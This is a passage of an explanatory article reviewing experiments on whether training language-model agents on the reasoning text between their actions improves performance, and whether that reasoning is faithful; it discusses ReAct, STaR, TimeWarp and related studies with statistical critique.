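# Thoughts between actions: what reasoning text does in the trajectories used to train language-model agents

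## What are the thoughts in an agent's trajectory, and how do they become training data?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by issuing commands, called actions. The program gives the model the task and the current situation as text, and the model writes an action. The program executes it in an environment, such as a web browser or a simulated household, and adds the result, called an observation, to the text. This cycle repeats until the task ends or the agent reaches a step limit. Many agents also write free text before an action, such as a plan, a remark on the last observation or a guess about where to look next. This text is the thought, which papers also call a rationale, a reasoning trace or a chain of thought. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, with observations, thoughts and actions in order.

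Trajectories are also training data. Developers often fine-tune a model on the records of successful attempts, which means adjusting its weights so that it becomes more likely to write the same text in the same situation. Thoughts usually make up most of that text. It is unclear whether training on them produces a better agent, or whether the thoughts the trained agent writes have much to do with what it does.

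### The ReAct format

The usual layout of a trajectory comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). At step t, an ordinary agent has a context c_t, which contains everything observed and done so far, and picks an action from a set A. *ReAct* enlarges this set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of all text, and defines a thought as an action from L. A thought changes nothing in the environment, so no observation comes back. Its only direct effect is to extend the context to c_{t+1} = (c_t, thought). The thought can then influence whatever the model writes next, though the definition doesn't guarantee that it will.

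The table below condenses one of Yao and colleagues' examples. The task, in a text game called ALFWorld, is to put a clean knife on a countertop. The agent is PaLM-540B, a large Google model that they prompted with example trajectories but did not train.

| Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| Plan: find a knife, clean it at the sink, put it on a countertop. Likely places include cabinets, drawers and countertops; begin with cabinet 1. | go to cabinet 1 | a bowl |
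| (none) | ten more moves: cabinets 2 to 6, drawers 1 to 3, countertops 1 and 2 | a knife on countertop 2 |
| Knife found; pick it up. | take knife 1 | the agent holds the knife |
| Knife in hand; the sink comes next. | go to sinkbasin 1 | a fork, a lettuce, a spatula |
| (none) | clean knife 1 | the knife is clean |
| Knife clean; a countertop comes next. | go to countertop 1 | a lettuce, a mug, a peppershaker, a spoon |
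| (none) | put knife 1 on countertop 1 | the task succeeds |

The trajectory has sixteen actions and five thoughts (the first row merges two). Some of the thoughts split up the goal or supply common sense about where knives are kept, and others mark a subgoal as done. The agent does most of its searching without writing a thought. The search is also sloppier than the plan. Three of the cabinets and all three drawers were closed, and the agent moved on without opening them.

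Yao and colleagues ran the same game with a prompt that contained only actions. The model found the knife, tried to clean it while standing at a countertop, was told that nothing happened, and then kept repeating the same few moves. Over 134 test games, the best of six ReAct prompts succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 45% for the best action-only prompt. (The action-only prompt printed in their appendix for this type of task still contains one thought, apparently by oversight, so the action-only prompts may not have been entirely free of thoughts.) These results gave people a reason to write thoughts into trajectories, but they don't show what training on thoughts does, because the model was frozen and imitated examples in its input.

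Researchers choose how often the agent writes a thought. Yao and colleagues put one before every action for question answering, but let the model decide when to write one for ALFWorld. Many later setups include a thought at every step. For example, *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the model produce a reasoning trace and then an action in each response.

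### The test environments

A handful of environments recur in the experiments. ALFWorld has six types of household task, and a single game can have more than 50 locations and take an expert more than 50 steps. ScienceWorld is a text environment in which the agent does science tasks by acting on simulated objects and reading what happens. WebShop imitates an online shop with 1.18 million real products. The agent has to find and buy an item that fits a written request, and its score is the share of the requested attributes that the purchase covers. In web navigation tasks, the agent clicks and types on web pages to reach a goal. In function calling, the agent writes calls to software functions and has to choose the right function and arguments; BFCL is a common benchmark for this. Several of the founding experiments also use HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from more than one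 Wikipedia passage. The agent has commands to search, look up text and submit its answer.

### The self-training loop

The basic recipe for turning attempts into training data is a loop. The current model attempts each training task one or more times. An outcome filter keeps only the trajectories in which the task succeeded. Supervised fine-tuning then raises the probability of the tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) in those trajectories. The new model attempts the tasks again, ideally solving some that the old one could not, and the loop repeats until scores stop rising.

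Fine-tuning a model on its own reasoning, kept only when the answer is correct, goes back to the Self-Taught Reasoner in *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The method involved no environment or sequence of actions, only a question, a rationale and an answer. Zelikman and colleagues prompted GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, with about ten worked examples and had it write a rationale and an answer for every training question. They fine-tuned on the cases where the answer was correct, then repeated the process. Each round fine-tuned the original pretrained model instead of the latest one, to limit overfitting. This loop reached 68.8% on CommonsenseQA, a five-option multiple-choice test, using only about 70% of the training questions. The same model fine-tuned on all of the questions to give answers directly reached 60.0%. A question that the model never solves provides no training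 signal, so they added a step called rationalisation for these questions, in which the model sees the correct answer and writes a rationale for it.

Yao and colleagues applied the idea to agents. They collected 3,000 ReAct trajectories that ended in correct HotpotQA answers and fine-tuned PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters to reproduce them. After fine-tuning, ReAct did best of the four formats they compared. They describe this as bootstrapping in the manner of STaR, but the thoughts came from the 540-billion-parameter PaLM model, so the smaller models were not learning from their own output.

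In *Re-ReST*, Dou, Yang and colleagues (2024) had agents learn from their own trajectories. They sampled three attempts per task, used the environment to score them, and fine-tuned the agent on the full sequence of thoughts and actions from each attempt that passed. With Llama-2-7B, a small open model, success on unseen ALFWorld games rose from 8.9% to 37.3%. On HotpotQA, a 13-billion-parameter version could learn only from the 37.1% of training questions it solved, but its score still rose from 20.0% to 27.6%. Because the kept trajectories contained good actions as well as thoughts, we can't tell how much of these gains came from the thoughts.

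### What the training loss covers

Take one step of a kept trajectory, with history h (the task and everything so far), thought r and action a. The loss that fine-tuning reduces is

$$\mathcal{L}(h, r, a) = -\log p(r \mid h) \; - \; \log p(a \mid h, r).$$

The first term falls as the model becomes more likely to write this thought, and the second falls as it becomes more likely to choose this action given the thought. By the chain rule of probability, the two add up to −log p(r, a | h). *Generative Reward Models* (2024) gives the same objective for STaR, with a question in place of the history and an answer in place of the action. The loss for a trajectory is the sum of this quantity over its steps.

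Each term is a sum over tokens, and thoughts are longer than actions. If a thought takes 60 tokens and an action takes 8, the thought accounts for 60 of the 68 trained tokens, or about 88%. The share remains high even when thoughts are sparse. A trajectory like the one with the knife, with five such thoughts and sixteen such actions, has 300 thought tokens and 128 action tokens, so thoughts make up 70% of the total.

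Token share is only a rough guide to how much a model learns from thoughts and from actions. A token the model already predicts with near certainty adds almost nothing to the loss, and thoughts tend to be full of stock phrases, so one surprising token in an action may matter more than a sentence of thought. But if a developer weights all tokens equally, most of the nominal training weight is on prose.

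Developers can change the balance in several ways that are easily confused. Action-only training removes the thoughts from the trajectories and leaves the loss −log p(a | h), so the model learns to act on the history alone. Loss masking keeps the text but gives some of its tokens no weight in the loss. If a developer masks the thoughts, the loss is −log p(a | h, r), which trains the model to act given a thought but not to write one. Liu and colleagues do the reverse on a random fraction of their examples, masking the action and training on the thought alone. *TimeWarp* (2026) trains web agents on a teacher's full response, including thinking, planning and memory tokens, rather than on action tokens only.

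Observations raise a similar choice, because the environment produces them and the agent never has to. Standard policy-gradient training (reinforcement learning that makes rewarded outputs more likely) leaves them out of the objective. *ReAct Meets ActRe* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes them so that the model also learns to predict how the environment responds.

The second term conditions the action on both the history and the thought. If the history alone is enough to predict the action, the model can get the same low loss on this term without using the thought.

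### What the outcome filter lets through

The filter depends on how the attempt ended and on nothing else. Zelikman and colleagues make this visible when they relate STaR to reinforcement learning. The gradient that their loop approximates is

$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\,\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)\,\nabla \log p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{r}_i \mid x_i)\right],$$

where x is the question, y the correct answer, and r̂ and ŷ the sampled rationale and answer. The indicator, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, contains no r̂. The term that it multiplies does. So whenever the answer is right, training reinforces the rationale along with it, whatever the rationale happened to contain.

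A filter that keeps successful trajectories can also keep false thoughts, as an invented example shows. Suppose that an agent is looking for a knife and has so far visited only the cabinets. It writes the thought "I saw a knife on countertop 2 earlier, so I will go back there", and goes to countertop 2. It has never been there before, but there happens to be a knife on it. The agent picks the knife up, cleans it and finishes the task. The filter keeps the trajectory, and fine-tuning makes the model more likely to report a memory that it does not have. In another house, the same habit sends it to an empty counter. The filter also discards good thoughts. If an agent reasons well for twenty steps and then runs out of moves, the filter discards all of its thoughts.

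Zelikman and colleagues assume that rationales which lead to correct answers are better on average than those which don't. This is plausible, but it depends on how much the thought affects the chance of success. Suppose that at history h the model writes thought r with probability p(r | h), and the attempt then succeeds with probability s(h, r). Among the kept trajectories that pass through h, r appears with probability proportional to p(r | h) × s(h, r). If the agent would take the same actions whatever it wrote, s(h, r) is the same for every r, and the surviving thoughts are a random sample of those the model writes at h. Outcome filtering therefore selects for good reasoning only to the extent that actions depend on reasoning, and that extent is disputed.

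The filter lets through more bad reasoning on some tasks than on others. In Zelikman and colleagues' addition problems, a mistake in the working nearly always produced a wrong sum, so the filter caught it. On CommonsenseQA, a guess is right about 20% of the time, and a simple heuristic, such as picking the option closest in meaning to the question, is right about 30% of the time. They found rationales there that reached the correct answer merely by asserting that it had the property in question. Sampling more varied rationales made things worse because it produced more right answers with wrong reasoning. They left filtering out bad reasoning as an open problem.

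Yao and colleagues checked 50 ReAct trajectories with correct HotpotQA answers by hand and found invented facts or reasoning in three of them (6%), compared with 14% when the model reasoned without access to Wikipedia. That rate is not alarming, but it comes from one model on one task. In longer tasks it could be higher or lower. An agent can't finish a game of ALFWorld by luck alone, but a run with sixteen actions leaves plenty of room for a bad thought whose damage later steps repair.

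### Who writes the thought, and when

In most of the cases so far, the agent wrote the thoughts itself before it acted. This is true of Dou and colleagues' trajectories and of the rationales in STaR's basic loop. The model could already write these thoughts unaided, and fine-tuning makes it do so more often.

In many experiments a stronger "teacher" model writes the thoughts instead. In *FireAct*, Chen, Shu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 answer questions with a search tool, converted the successful attempts to ReAct format and fine-tuned smaller "student" models on them. Fine-tuning on 500 of these trajectories raised Llama-2-7B's score on HotpotQA from 14.8% to 26.2%. The teacher's thoughts still come before its actions, but they may draw on knowledge the student lacks. The student might then learn to imitate the style of the reasoning without learning to reason that way. One reason Dou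 and colleagues give for preferring self-training is that its data match the agent's own predictions more closely. It is also hard to tell how much of a gain from teacher-written trajectories comes from the thoughts, since the student is copying better actions too.

A thought can also be written after the action has been chosen, to explain it. STaR's rationalisation works this way, as does the method of Yang and colleagues, who sample an action at random and have a second model, ActRe, explain it. The finished trajectory puts the explanation before the action, so the layout doesn't show that the action came first, and the loss treats the explanation like any other thought.

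Who writes a thought and when it is written can vary independently. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations and a smaller open model, Mistral-7B, trained on them, so those thoughts were both post-hoc and teacher-written. Results from one arrangement may not hold for another.

### Helping and being faithful

To test whether thoughts improve performance, researchers can train one agent on trajectories with thoughts and an otherwise identical agent on the same trajectories without them, then count the tasks each completes. Whether thoughts are faithful, meaning that they reflect what actually determined the actions, is a separate question. Researchers can partly test this by, for example, changing a thought and recording whether the action changes too.

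It is tempting to infer faithfulness from helpfulness, on the grounds that if the agent does better with its thoughts it must be using them. Liu and colleagues explain why this doesn't follow. Training on trajectories with thoughts may also make the model better at predicting the action directly from the history, and a higher success rate doesn't separate that from better use of the thought. The reverse inference fails as well, because an agent can follow its thoughts closely and have bad ones. Returning to the knife on countertop 2, with two invented agents:

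- Helpful but not faithful: the agent completes more games than its action-only twin, but it goes to countertop 2 even when an experimenter rewrites its thought to say "fridge".
- Faithful but not helpful: the agent goes wherever its thought says, but the thought keeps saying "fridge", and the action-only twin, which heads straight for the countertop, completes more games.

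## Do agents trained with thoughts outperform agents trained on actions alone?

Agents trained with thoughts outperform agents trained on actions alone in most published comparisons. In some experiments the advantage is a few percentage points, which could easily be chance, and in one it is more than twenty. The experiments are limited to small models, mostly with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and to thoughts written by a stronger model.

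A clean comparison would train two agents on the same trajectories, one with the thoughts and one without, and test each in the format it was trained on. None of the experiments below does all of this.

### PaLM on HotpotQA

The oldest comparison comes from the 2022 experiment in which Yao and colleagues fine-tuned smaller PaLM models on PaLM-540B's trajectories, using four formats. ReAct includes thoughts, searches and search results. Act omits only the thoughts, so the relevant comparison is between ReAct and Act. In the other two formats, the model doesn't search and either answers immediately or reasons before answering.

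When the smaller models were prompted with only a few examples, ReAct was the worst of the four formats. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning both reasoning and acting from so few examples. After fine-tuning, ReAct was the best. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model outperformed the 62-billion-parameter model prompted in any of the four formats. The fine-tuned 62-billion-parameter model outperformed PaLM-540B prompted in any of them, so it scored more than 29.4%.

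It's harder to say how much of this was due to the thoughts. Yao and colleagues plotted the fine-tuned scores without printing the numbers, and they don't quantify the gap between ReAct and Act. They emphasise instead that the two formats with searches did much better than the two without. They argue that fine-tuning on answers teaches a model to memorise facts, some of them possibly invented, while fine-tuning on searches teaches it how to look facts up. So a good part of the improvement probably came from the actions. When they prompted PaLM-540B instead of fine-tuning a smaller model, adding thoughts raised the score on the same questions from 25.7% to 27.4%.

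The two training sets also contained different actions. Yao and colleagues appear to have collected 3,000 correct trajectories separately for each format. If so, the Act student learned from a teacher that searched without thoughts, rather than from ReAct trajectories with the thoughts deleted. If thoughts helped the teacher search well, the ReAct student had better searches to copy, and it could have performed better even if it learned nothing from the thoughts themselves.

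### Eight versions of the same training data

*TimeWarp* (2026) avoids this problem because all of its training sets come from the same trajectories. This web navigation benchmark by Md Farhan Ishmam and Kenneth Marino has an imitation encyclopedia, news site and shop, each in six versions that follow the web design of different periods. One goal is to find out whether two football articles appeared on the same day. Another is to start from the encyclopedia, find the cheapest nuts in the shop, order them and report the confirmation code. People succeed at about 97% of the tasks.

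The teacher, GPT-5, wrote some thinking, a plan, a memory note and an action at each step, in that order. The first three count as thoughts. GPT-5 attempted 128 training goals in each of the six versions, or 768 tasks, and the outcome filter kept 757 trajectories. The main student was Qwen-3 4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters.

For the ablation, Ishmam and Marino used a parser to cut each of GPT-5's responses down to the parts they wanted, and fine-tuned the student on what remained. Three kinds of text can each be present or absent, which gives eight training sets. They tested the resulting agents on the sixth version of the sites. The success rates are below. The last column isn't in the paper but follows from its percentages.

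| Trained on the action plus | Encyclopedia | News | Shop | Several sites | Overall | Successes in 309 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 16.1% | 42.4% | 17.3% | 21.7% | 23.3% | 72 |
| thinking | 19.4% | 31.8% | 16.0% | 40.6% | 25.9% | 80 |
| memory | 18.3% | 40.9% | 11.1% | 36.2% | 25.2% | 78 |
| planning | 17.2% | 45.5% | 25.9% | 34.8% | 29.5% | 91 |
| thinking and memory | 22.6% | 47.0% | 22.2% | 36.2% | 30.7% | 95 |
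| thinking and planning | 25.8% | 39.4% | 18.5% | 50.7% | 32.4% | 100 |
| memory and planning | 21.5% | 47.0% | 33.3% | 47.8% | 35.9% | 111 |
| all three | 31.2% | 47.0% | 30.9% | 49.3% | 38.5% | 119 |

The benchmark has 231 goals, so 128 training goals leave 103 for testing. Ishmam and Marino ran each test three times, for 309 runs in total. The percentages fit this exactly, since each is a whole number of successes out of 93, 66, 81 or 69 runs, which is three runs per goal for groups of 31, 22, 27 and 23 goals.

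Adding thinking to the actions therefore produced eight more successes in 309 runs. If every run were an independent trial, the standard error of the difference (roughly, how much it would typically vary by chance) would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.233 \times 0.767 + 0.259 \times 0.741}{309}} \approx 3.5 \text{ percentage points},$$

and the observed difference is only 2.6 points. The runs aren't really independent, because a goal that is too hard for the agent will tend to defeat it all three times, and this makes the result less certain. Testing both agents on the same goals makes it somewhat more certain. Either way, nobody should conclude much from 23.3% against 25.9%.

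But training on all three kinds of text led to 47 more successes than training on actions alone, a difference of 15.2 points, or about four standard errors. The difference is still more than two standard errors if we treat the three runs of each goal as a single trial. So for this student on these tasks, training on the full response produced a better agent than training on actions alone.

We can also use the whole table to estimate how much each kind of text contributes. Four pairs of rows differ only in whether the training data included thinking. Adding it produced 8, 17, 9 and 8 more successes, an average of 10.5 runs or 3.4 points. The corresponding averages are 4.9 points for memory and 7.8 for planning, so thinking seems to have been the least valuable of the three. If we again treat runs as independent, two standard errors for these averages is about 3.7 points. The average effect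 of thinking is slightly smaller than that, and the other two are larger. But thinking helped in all four pairs, which makes it more likely that its effect is real.

Memory notes would help because the agent can't see earlier pages. Web pages are long, so its context includes only the current page and its own previous responses. If it has to compare the dates of two articles, it loses the first date when it opens the second article, unless it wrote the date down. An agent that writes only actions can't take notes, and part of its low score may be due to this restriction rather than a lack of reasoning. It might do much better if earlier pages stayed in its context.

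The results for different sites fit this explanation reasonably well. Tasks that span several sites require the agent to carry information from one to another, and every kind of text helped on these tasks. The agent trained on actions alone succeeded in 15 of 69 runs, while the other seven each succeeded in 24 to 35. On the news site, the agent trained on actions alone succeeded in 28 of 66 runs and the one trained on the full response in 31, so three kinds of thought together made almost no difference. Training on thinking alone lowered the news score to 21 of 66, although with so few runs this may be chance.

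### Three students

Ishmam and Marino also trained three students on trajectories from all six versions of the sites and tested them on all six. This gave 1,854 test runs per agent instead of 309, but still only 103 different goals. The students were the same Qwen-3 4B; its "thinking" variant, which already writes a long chain of reasoning before it responds; and Llama-3.1 8B, an older model from Meta.

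| Student | Before training | Actions only | Actions and thinking | Full response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 20.4% | 18.5% | 27.4% | 37.7% |
| Qwen-3 4B Thinking | 28.8% | 12.6% | 23.7% | 27.4% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.7% | 0.3% | 23.6% | 27.0% |

These results are better evidence for thinking than the eight-way table. Adding thinking to the actions raised the score by 8.9, 11.1 and 23.3 points, differences that are hard to attribute to chance in the test runs. The full response did better still for every student. Ishmam and Marino also found that full-response agents did much better than action-only ones on WebArena-Lite, a separate set of web tasks, so the advantage isn't specific to their own sites. They say their findings agree with two earlier papers on training web agents, *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2025) and *WebCoT* (Hu, Fang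 and colleagues, 2025).

However, the two sets of results are inconsistent. The second experiment includes separate scores for the sixth version of the sites, which the eight-way comparison also used. On that version, Qwen-3 4B scored 16.5% after action-only training and 32.7% with thinking added, compared with 23.3% and 25.9% in the eight-way table. The full-response agent scored 38.5% in both. The estimated benefit of thinking is therefore either 16.2 or 2.6 percentage points for what seems to be the same student, data and test.

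The paper doesn't explain this. It may leave out some difference in the set-up. Or the agents may come from separate training runs, and fine-tuning the same model twice on the same data may give noticeably different agents. The three runs behind each score seem to repeat only the test, so the reported standard errors wouldn't capture variation between training runs. If that variation is large, rows of the eight-way table that differ by five or six points may be in the wrong order.

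The thinking variant of Qwen was the only model to score slightly lower after full-response training than before (27.4% against 28.8%). The overall drop is about one standard error, but the score changed more on some groups of tasks, falling from 26.9% to 16.1% on the encyclopedia and rising from 29.0% to 37.5% on tasks that span several sites. Ishmam and Marino suggest that the teacher's way of reasoning may not have matched the student's.

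This is plausible, but the drop didn't appear in a separate experiment on how well training carries over to unfamiliar designs. There, the same student was trained on the full responses from only the first five versions, and its scores on all six averaged 31.4%, above the untrained model. It would be strange if adding the sixth version to the training data caused the drop. The safer reading is that this student gained little or nothing overall from GPT-5's thoughts and actions, whereas the ordinary Qwen model gained 17 points from the same data.

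### Long reasoning and reinforcement learning

Developers often fine-tune an agent on trajectories first, then improve it with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for succeeding in new attempts. Any advantage from including thoughts in the trajectories might grow or disappear during reinforcement learning.

In *WebAgent-R1*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025) studied both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, using the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite as their test. These tasks involve a discussion forum, a code repository, a content management system, a map and a shop. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-3B on 9,460 public demonstrations and another on the demonstrations with long chains of thought added by a strong reasoning model. They then trained both copies with reinforcement learning on 647 further tasks.

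| Training data for the first stage | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Standard demonstrations | 20.0% | 33.9% |
| Demonstrations with long reasoning | 24.5% | 30.3% |

The student trained with long reasoning did better after the first stage but worse after the second. Wei and colleagues describe its result after the first stage as "much higher". They suggest that it later fell behind because it had learned rigid patterns of reasoning, which kept it from exploring and finding better strategies during reinforcement learning.

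But with 165 tasks, the first gap is only about seven tasks and the second is six, and each is within about one standard error of zero. The long-reasoning agent gained less from reinforcement learning (5.8 points versus 13.9), but this difference could also be chance. The results are compatible with a modest benefit from long reasoning that lasts, one that reverses, or no benefit at all. The experiment is useful mainly as a warning against assuming that whatever helps in fine-tuning will still help at the end of training.

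Also, the standard demonstrations may contain some reasoning. Wei and colleagues write the fine-tuning loss as the probability of an action given the history, but they use "action" for everything the agent generates at a step. The comparison may therefore be between long reasoning and a little reasoning.

*ML-Agent* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how much can depend on the second stage. It trained Qwen2.5-7B to improve a given machine-learning program by editing and running it. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, wrote 10,000 trajectories on nine tasks. Before each action, the format called for a reflection on the last result, a research plan that the model copied forward and updated, a check of which claims the results had confirmed, and a thought about what to do next. The plan serves much the same purpose as *TimeWarp*'s planning and memory text.

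After fine-tuning on all of this, the agent's average improvement over the starting program on ten unfamiliar tasks was close to zero. Reinforcement learning then raised it to about 16%. When Liu, Chai and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning, the final agent made the programs worse by an average of 6.2%, so the trajectories were a necessary preparation for reinforcement learning. Skipping the stage removes the teacher's actions as well as its thoughts, so we can't tell from this result which of the two the agent needed. But Liu, Chai and colleagues credit the stage with teaching the agent to write valid commands and to try a wider range of them, and neither of these obviously requires thoughts.

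### Agents that do well without thoughts

Some agents trained only on actions perform very well. Yao and colleagues mention one in a footnote, LM-BUTLER, which Micheli and Fleuret (2021) made by fine-tuning GPT-2 medium, a model with only about 350 million parameters, on 3,553 ALFWorld tasks. Its success rate is usually given as 96%. PaLM-540B, prompted to write thoughts, reached 71% with its best prompt. BUTLER, an earlier agent that also learned by imitating an expert, reached 37%.

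LM-BUTLER is a problem for the view that agents need to learn to reason in words, because it reached 96% without thoughts in its training data. Nobody trained a matching GPT-2 on the same demonstrations with thoughts added, so there is no direct comparison, but an agent at 96% has hardly any room to improve. Training on thoughts also doesn't guarantee a good result in the same environment. The 7-billion-parameter model that Dou and colleagues trained on its own thoughts and actions reached 37.3% on unseen games. Its data was far worse, since it could copy only its own successes and not an expert's, and this evidently mattered more than whether the data included thoughts.

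ALFWorld may be an unusually good environment for action-only training. Each of its six task types follows a fixed outline, such as find, take, clean and put down. After training on thousands of expert examples, a model can usually predict the expert's next action from the history, so the loss −log p(a | h) can get close to its minimum with no thought between the history and the action. In *TimeWarp*, the action is harder to predict from the history because the tasks are more varied, the student had only 757 trajectories to learn from, and the history leaves out the pages the agent has already read.

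If this is right, thoughts may partly substitute for data. Yang and colleagues' agent, which trained on thoughts, also reached 96% on ALFWorld, with 600 training tasks instead of 3,553. This is suggestive, but their student was about twenty times larger than GPT-2 medium and they collected the data differently, so the smaller number of tasks could have other explanations.

As Ishmam and Marino increased the number of training trajectories, the score of an action-only agent levelled off, while the score of a full-response agent kept rising roughly in a straight line. But the agents differed in more than thoughts, as Ishmam and Marino acknowledge. The action-only agent's trajectories all came from one version of the sites, and the other agent's came from all six. The flat curve may just mean that more examples from the same version stop being useful. If thoughts did cause the gap to widen as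 the data grew, that would be the opposite of what one would expect if they were a substitute for data.

VisualAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that work with images, provides a different kind of contrary evidence. It reports that models could do without thoughts, but the experiment changed only the prompt and involved no training, so it bears only indirectly on what training on thoughts does. Other prompting results favor thoughts. Wei and colleagues compared prompts with and without a thinking format on WebArena-Lite, and the format raised the success rate of OpenAI's o4-mini from 15.9% to 36.9%. Two small open models also improved, from 3.2% to 6.1% and from 4.8% to 8.5%.

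The models didn't write more per step when they used the thinking format, but they took more steps. The average response from o4-mini went from 56 to 57 tokens, while its number of steps went from 5 to 10. One of the small models went from 6 steps to 17. So the format seems to have helped largely by keeping the agent going for longer. If trained agents behave the same way, part of the advantage of thoughts might come from taking more steps, and a developer might get some of it just by telling an action-only agent not to stop so early.

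### Other differences between the agents

Even when two agents learn from the same trajectories, training one of them with thoughts changes several other things. Some of these changes could raise its score without improving its reasoning.

Ishmam and Marino tested every agent with reasoning, planning and memory switched on, including the agents trained on actions alone. Those agents were presumably prompted for kinds of text they had been trained to leave out. This may have hurt their performance, and the results contain signs that something did.

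All three students scored lower after action-only training than before it. The drop was trivial for two of them, but the thinking variant of Qwen fell from 28.8% to 12.6%. Such a large drop is surprising, because the student was learning to copy actions that GPT-5 had used to complete 757 tasks much like the test tasks.

Llama's result is even more puzzling, because after action-only training on all six versions it solved 1.3% of the news tasks, while Qwen-3 4B solved 34.9% after training on the same actions. Evidently, an agent can solve news tasks without having learned written reasoning from the teacher. Llama can also learn to browse by imitation, since Wei and colleagues raised the same model's score on WebArena-Lite from 8.5% to 20.6% by fine-tuning it on their standard demonstrations. The action-only Llama probably did poorly because it often produced responses that the website software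 couldn't use. If so, much of the 23-point advantage of thinking for Llama would come from learning to respond in the right format.

**The student's earlier training.** An agent trained with thoughts may outperform an otherwise identical agent trained on actions alone because the thoughts taught it something, or because training on actions alone destroyed an ability it already had. The second explanation seems to fit the thinking variant of Qwen. It could already reason at length, which is presumably why it started 8 points ahead of the ordinary model. Fine-tuning on bare actions trains a model to act without reasoning first. Adding GPT-5's thinking to the data raised the score to 23.7%, which is 11 points higher than with actions alone but still 5 points lower than before fine-tuning.

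For the ordinary Qwen model, in contrast, training on actions and thinking raised the score 7 points above the untrained level. The untrained score matters because comparing only the two trained agents for each model would suggest that both Qwen models had benefited from thinking to about the same degree.

Masking the thoughts from the loss would avoid teaching the student to skip them, and the student would write its own thoughts at test time. None of *TimeWarp*'s eight training sets does this, and its action-only setting removes the thoughts from the target.

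A student's earlier training can also interfere with learning more directly. Liu, Chai and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on a version of Qwen-7B that had learned to imitate the long reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. It couldn't produce valid actions, which they attribute to formatting habits from the earlier training. An ordinary instruction-following version of the same model did learn, but it improved only on the tasks it trained on and got worse at unfamiliar ones. A result for one student may therefore not hold for another, even one of the same size and family.

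In all of these experiments, the agent was trained on thoughts written by another model. PaLM-540B wrote them for smaller PaLM models, GPT-5 wrote them for Qwen and Llama, and an unrelated reasoning model wrote the long chains for Wei and colleagues. A model trained on a better model's thoughts may pick up knowledge, as well as habits such as checking a date before answering. Thoughts it could have written itself contain much less that is new to it. The closest test of self-written thoughts comes from Zelikman and colleagues, who used CommonsenseQA, a task with no sequence of actions. GPT-J scored 68.8% after training on its own rationales and 60.0% after training on answers alone.

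GPT-5 had even more outside help when it produced the thoughts in *TimeWarp*. Before it attempted a training task, a panel of three models (GPT-5, Google's Gemini-3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.1) drafted a plan, and a person improved it, adding checkpoints. GPT-5 then received the plan and the correct answer. Without the human improvements, it succeeded in only 60 to 70% of a sample of tasks, compared with 98.6% with them.

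The planning text in the training data partly passes on what people had worked out about how to do these tasks, which might be why planning was the most valuable of the three kinds of text. The student has to write its own plans at test time, so it must have learned something general from the examples, but the test goals belong to the same categories as the training goals. A model that generated its own trajectories would have no such plans to learn from, so we shouldn't expect it to gain 15 points from its own thoughts just because Qwen-3 4B did from GPT-5's.

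**Training settings.** Ishmam and Marino chose to train for three passes through the data based on the full-response agent's results. With Qwen-3 4B, that agent scored 31.4% after one pass, 38.5% after three and 30.1% after five. These scores come from the same test goals as the ablation, so the 38.5% in the eight-way table is the best of several attempts. They report no similar search for the action-only agent. Training for one or five passes instead of three lowered the full-response agent's score by 7 or 8 points, and the action-only agent might do best with a different number of passes.

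Agents trained with thoughts might do better for reasons unrelated to what the thoughts say. If a thought takes 60 tokens and an action 8, an agent trained on both learns from 68 tokens at that step, while an agent trained on actions alone learns from 8. Training software usually averages the loss over the tokens it trains on, so each action token counts for 8.5 times as much for the action-only agent. With the same learning rate and number of passes, that agent may therefore fit its few tokens too closely and do worse on new tasks. A useful control would replace the real thoughts with irrelevant text of the same length, such as thoughts from unrelated trajectories. This would keep the number of tokens and the weight on each action the same. If an agent trained this way did as well as the one trained with real thoughts, the content of the thoughts couldn't explain the advantage over the action-only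 agent.

Thoughts often name the object or link that the next action will use. Learning to write "the date should be in the second article, so open that" therefore also trains the agent to choose the second article. Part of the gain may come from the agent getting better at choosing actions directly from the history, and success rates alone can't rule this out. To measure this effect, researchers have to make the trained agent act without writing a thought first and see how much of the improvement remains.

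## Does the gain come from learning to reason or from learning the action directly?

An agent trained with thoughts may do better than an otherwise identical agent trained only on actions because it has learned to write thoughts that lead it to better actions. Or training with thoughts may have improved its direct action, meaning the action it gives when it has to answer without writing a thought first. In that case, the agent could stop writing thoughts after training without losing the gain.

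These explanations predict different results if the agent skips the thought at test time. An agent that has learned to use thoughts should lose most of its advantage, while an agent that has learned better direct actions should keep most of it. Both explanations can be partly true, so it helps to divide up the gain. Let A be the score of the action-only agent, T the score of the agent trained with thoughts when it writes them, and D the score of that same agent when it acts directly. Then

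$$T - A = (T - D) + (D - A).$$

Testing an agent trained on thoughts both with and without writing them shows how much writing a thought adds at test time. Comparing its score without thoughts to that of an agent trained only on actions shows how much training on thoughts adds even if the agent never writes one. Comparisons like the one in *TimeWarp* don't report how the thought-trained agent scores without writing thoughts, so they can't separate the two effects.

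### Forcing a direct action

Liu and colleagues measured T and D repeatedly during training. They had GPT-5.4 attempt tasks in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and BFCL, kept the successful trajectories, and used them to fine-tune Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. So a stronger teacher wrote all the thoughts. In the two text games, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the prompt at each step contains the task, recent observations and actions, the current observation and the available actions, but not the agent's earlier thoughts.

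The agent normally writes its reasoning, then an opening action tag, then the action itself. To get a direct action, Liu and colleagues started the response with the opening tag, so the model had to continue with an action.

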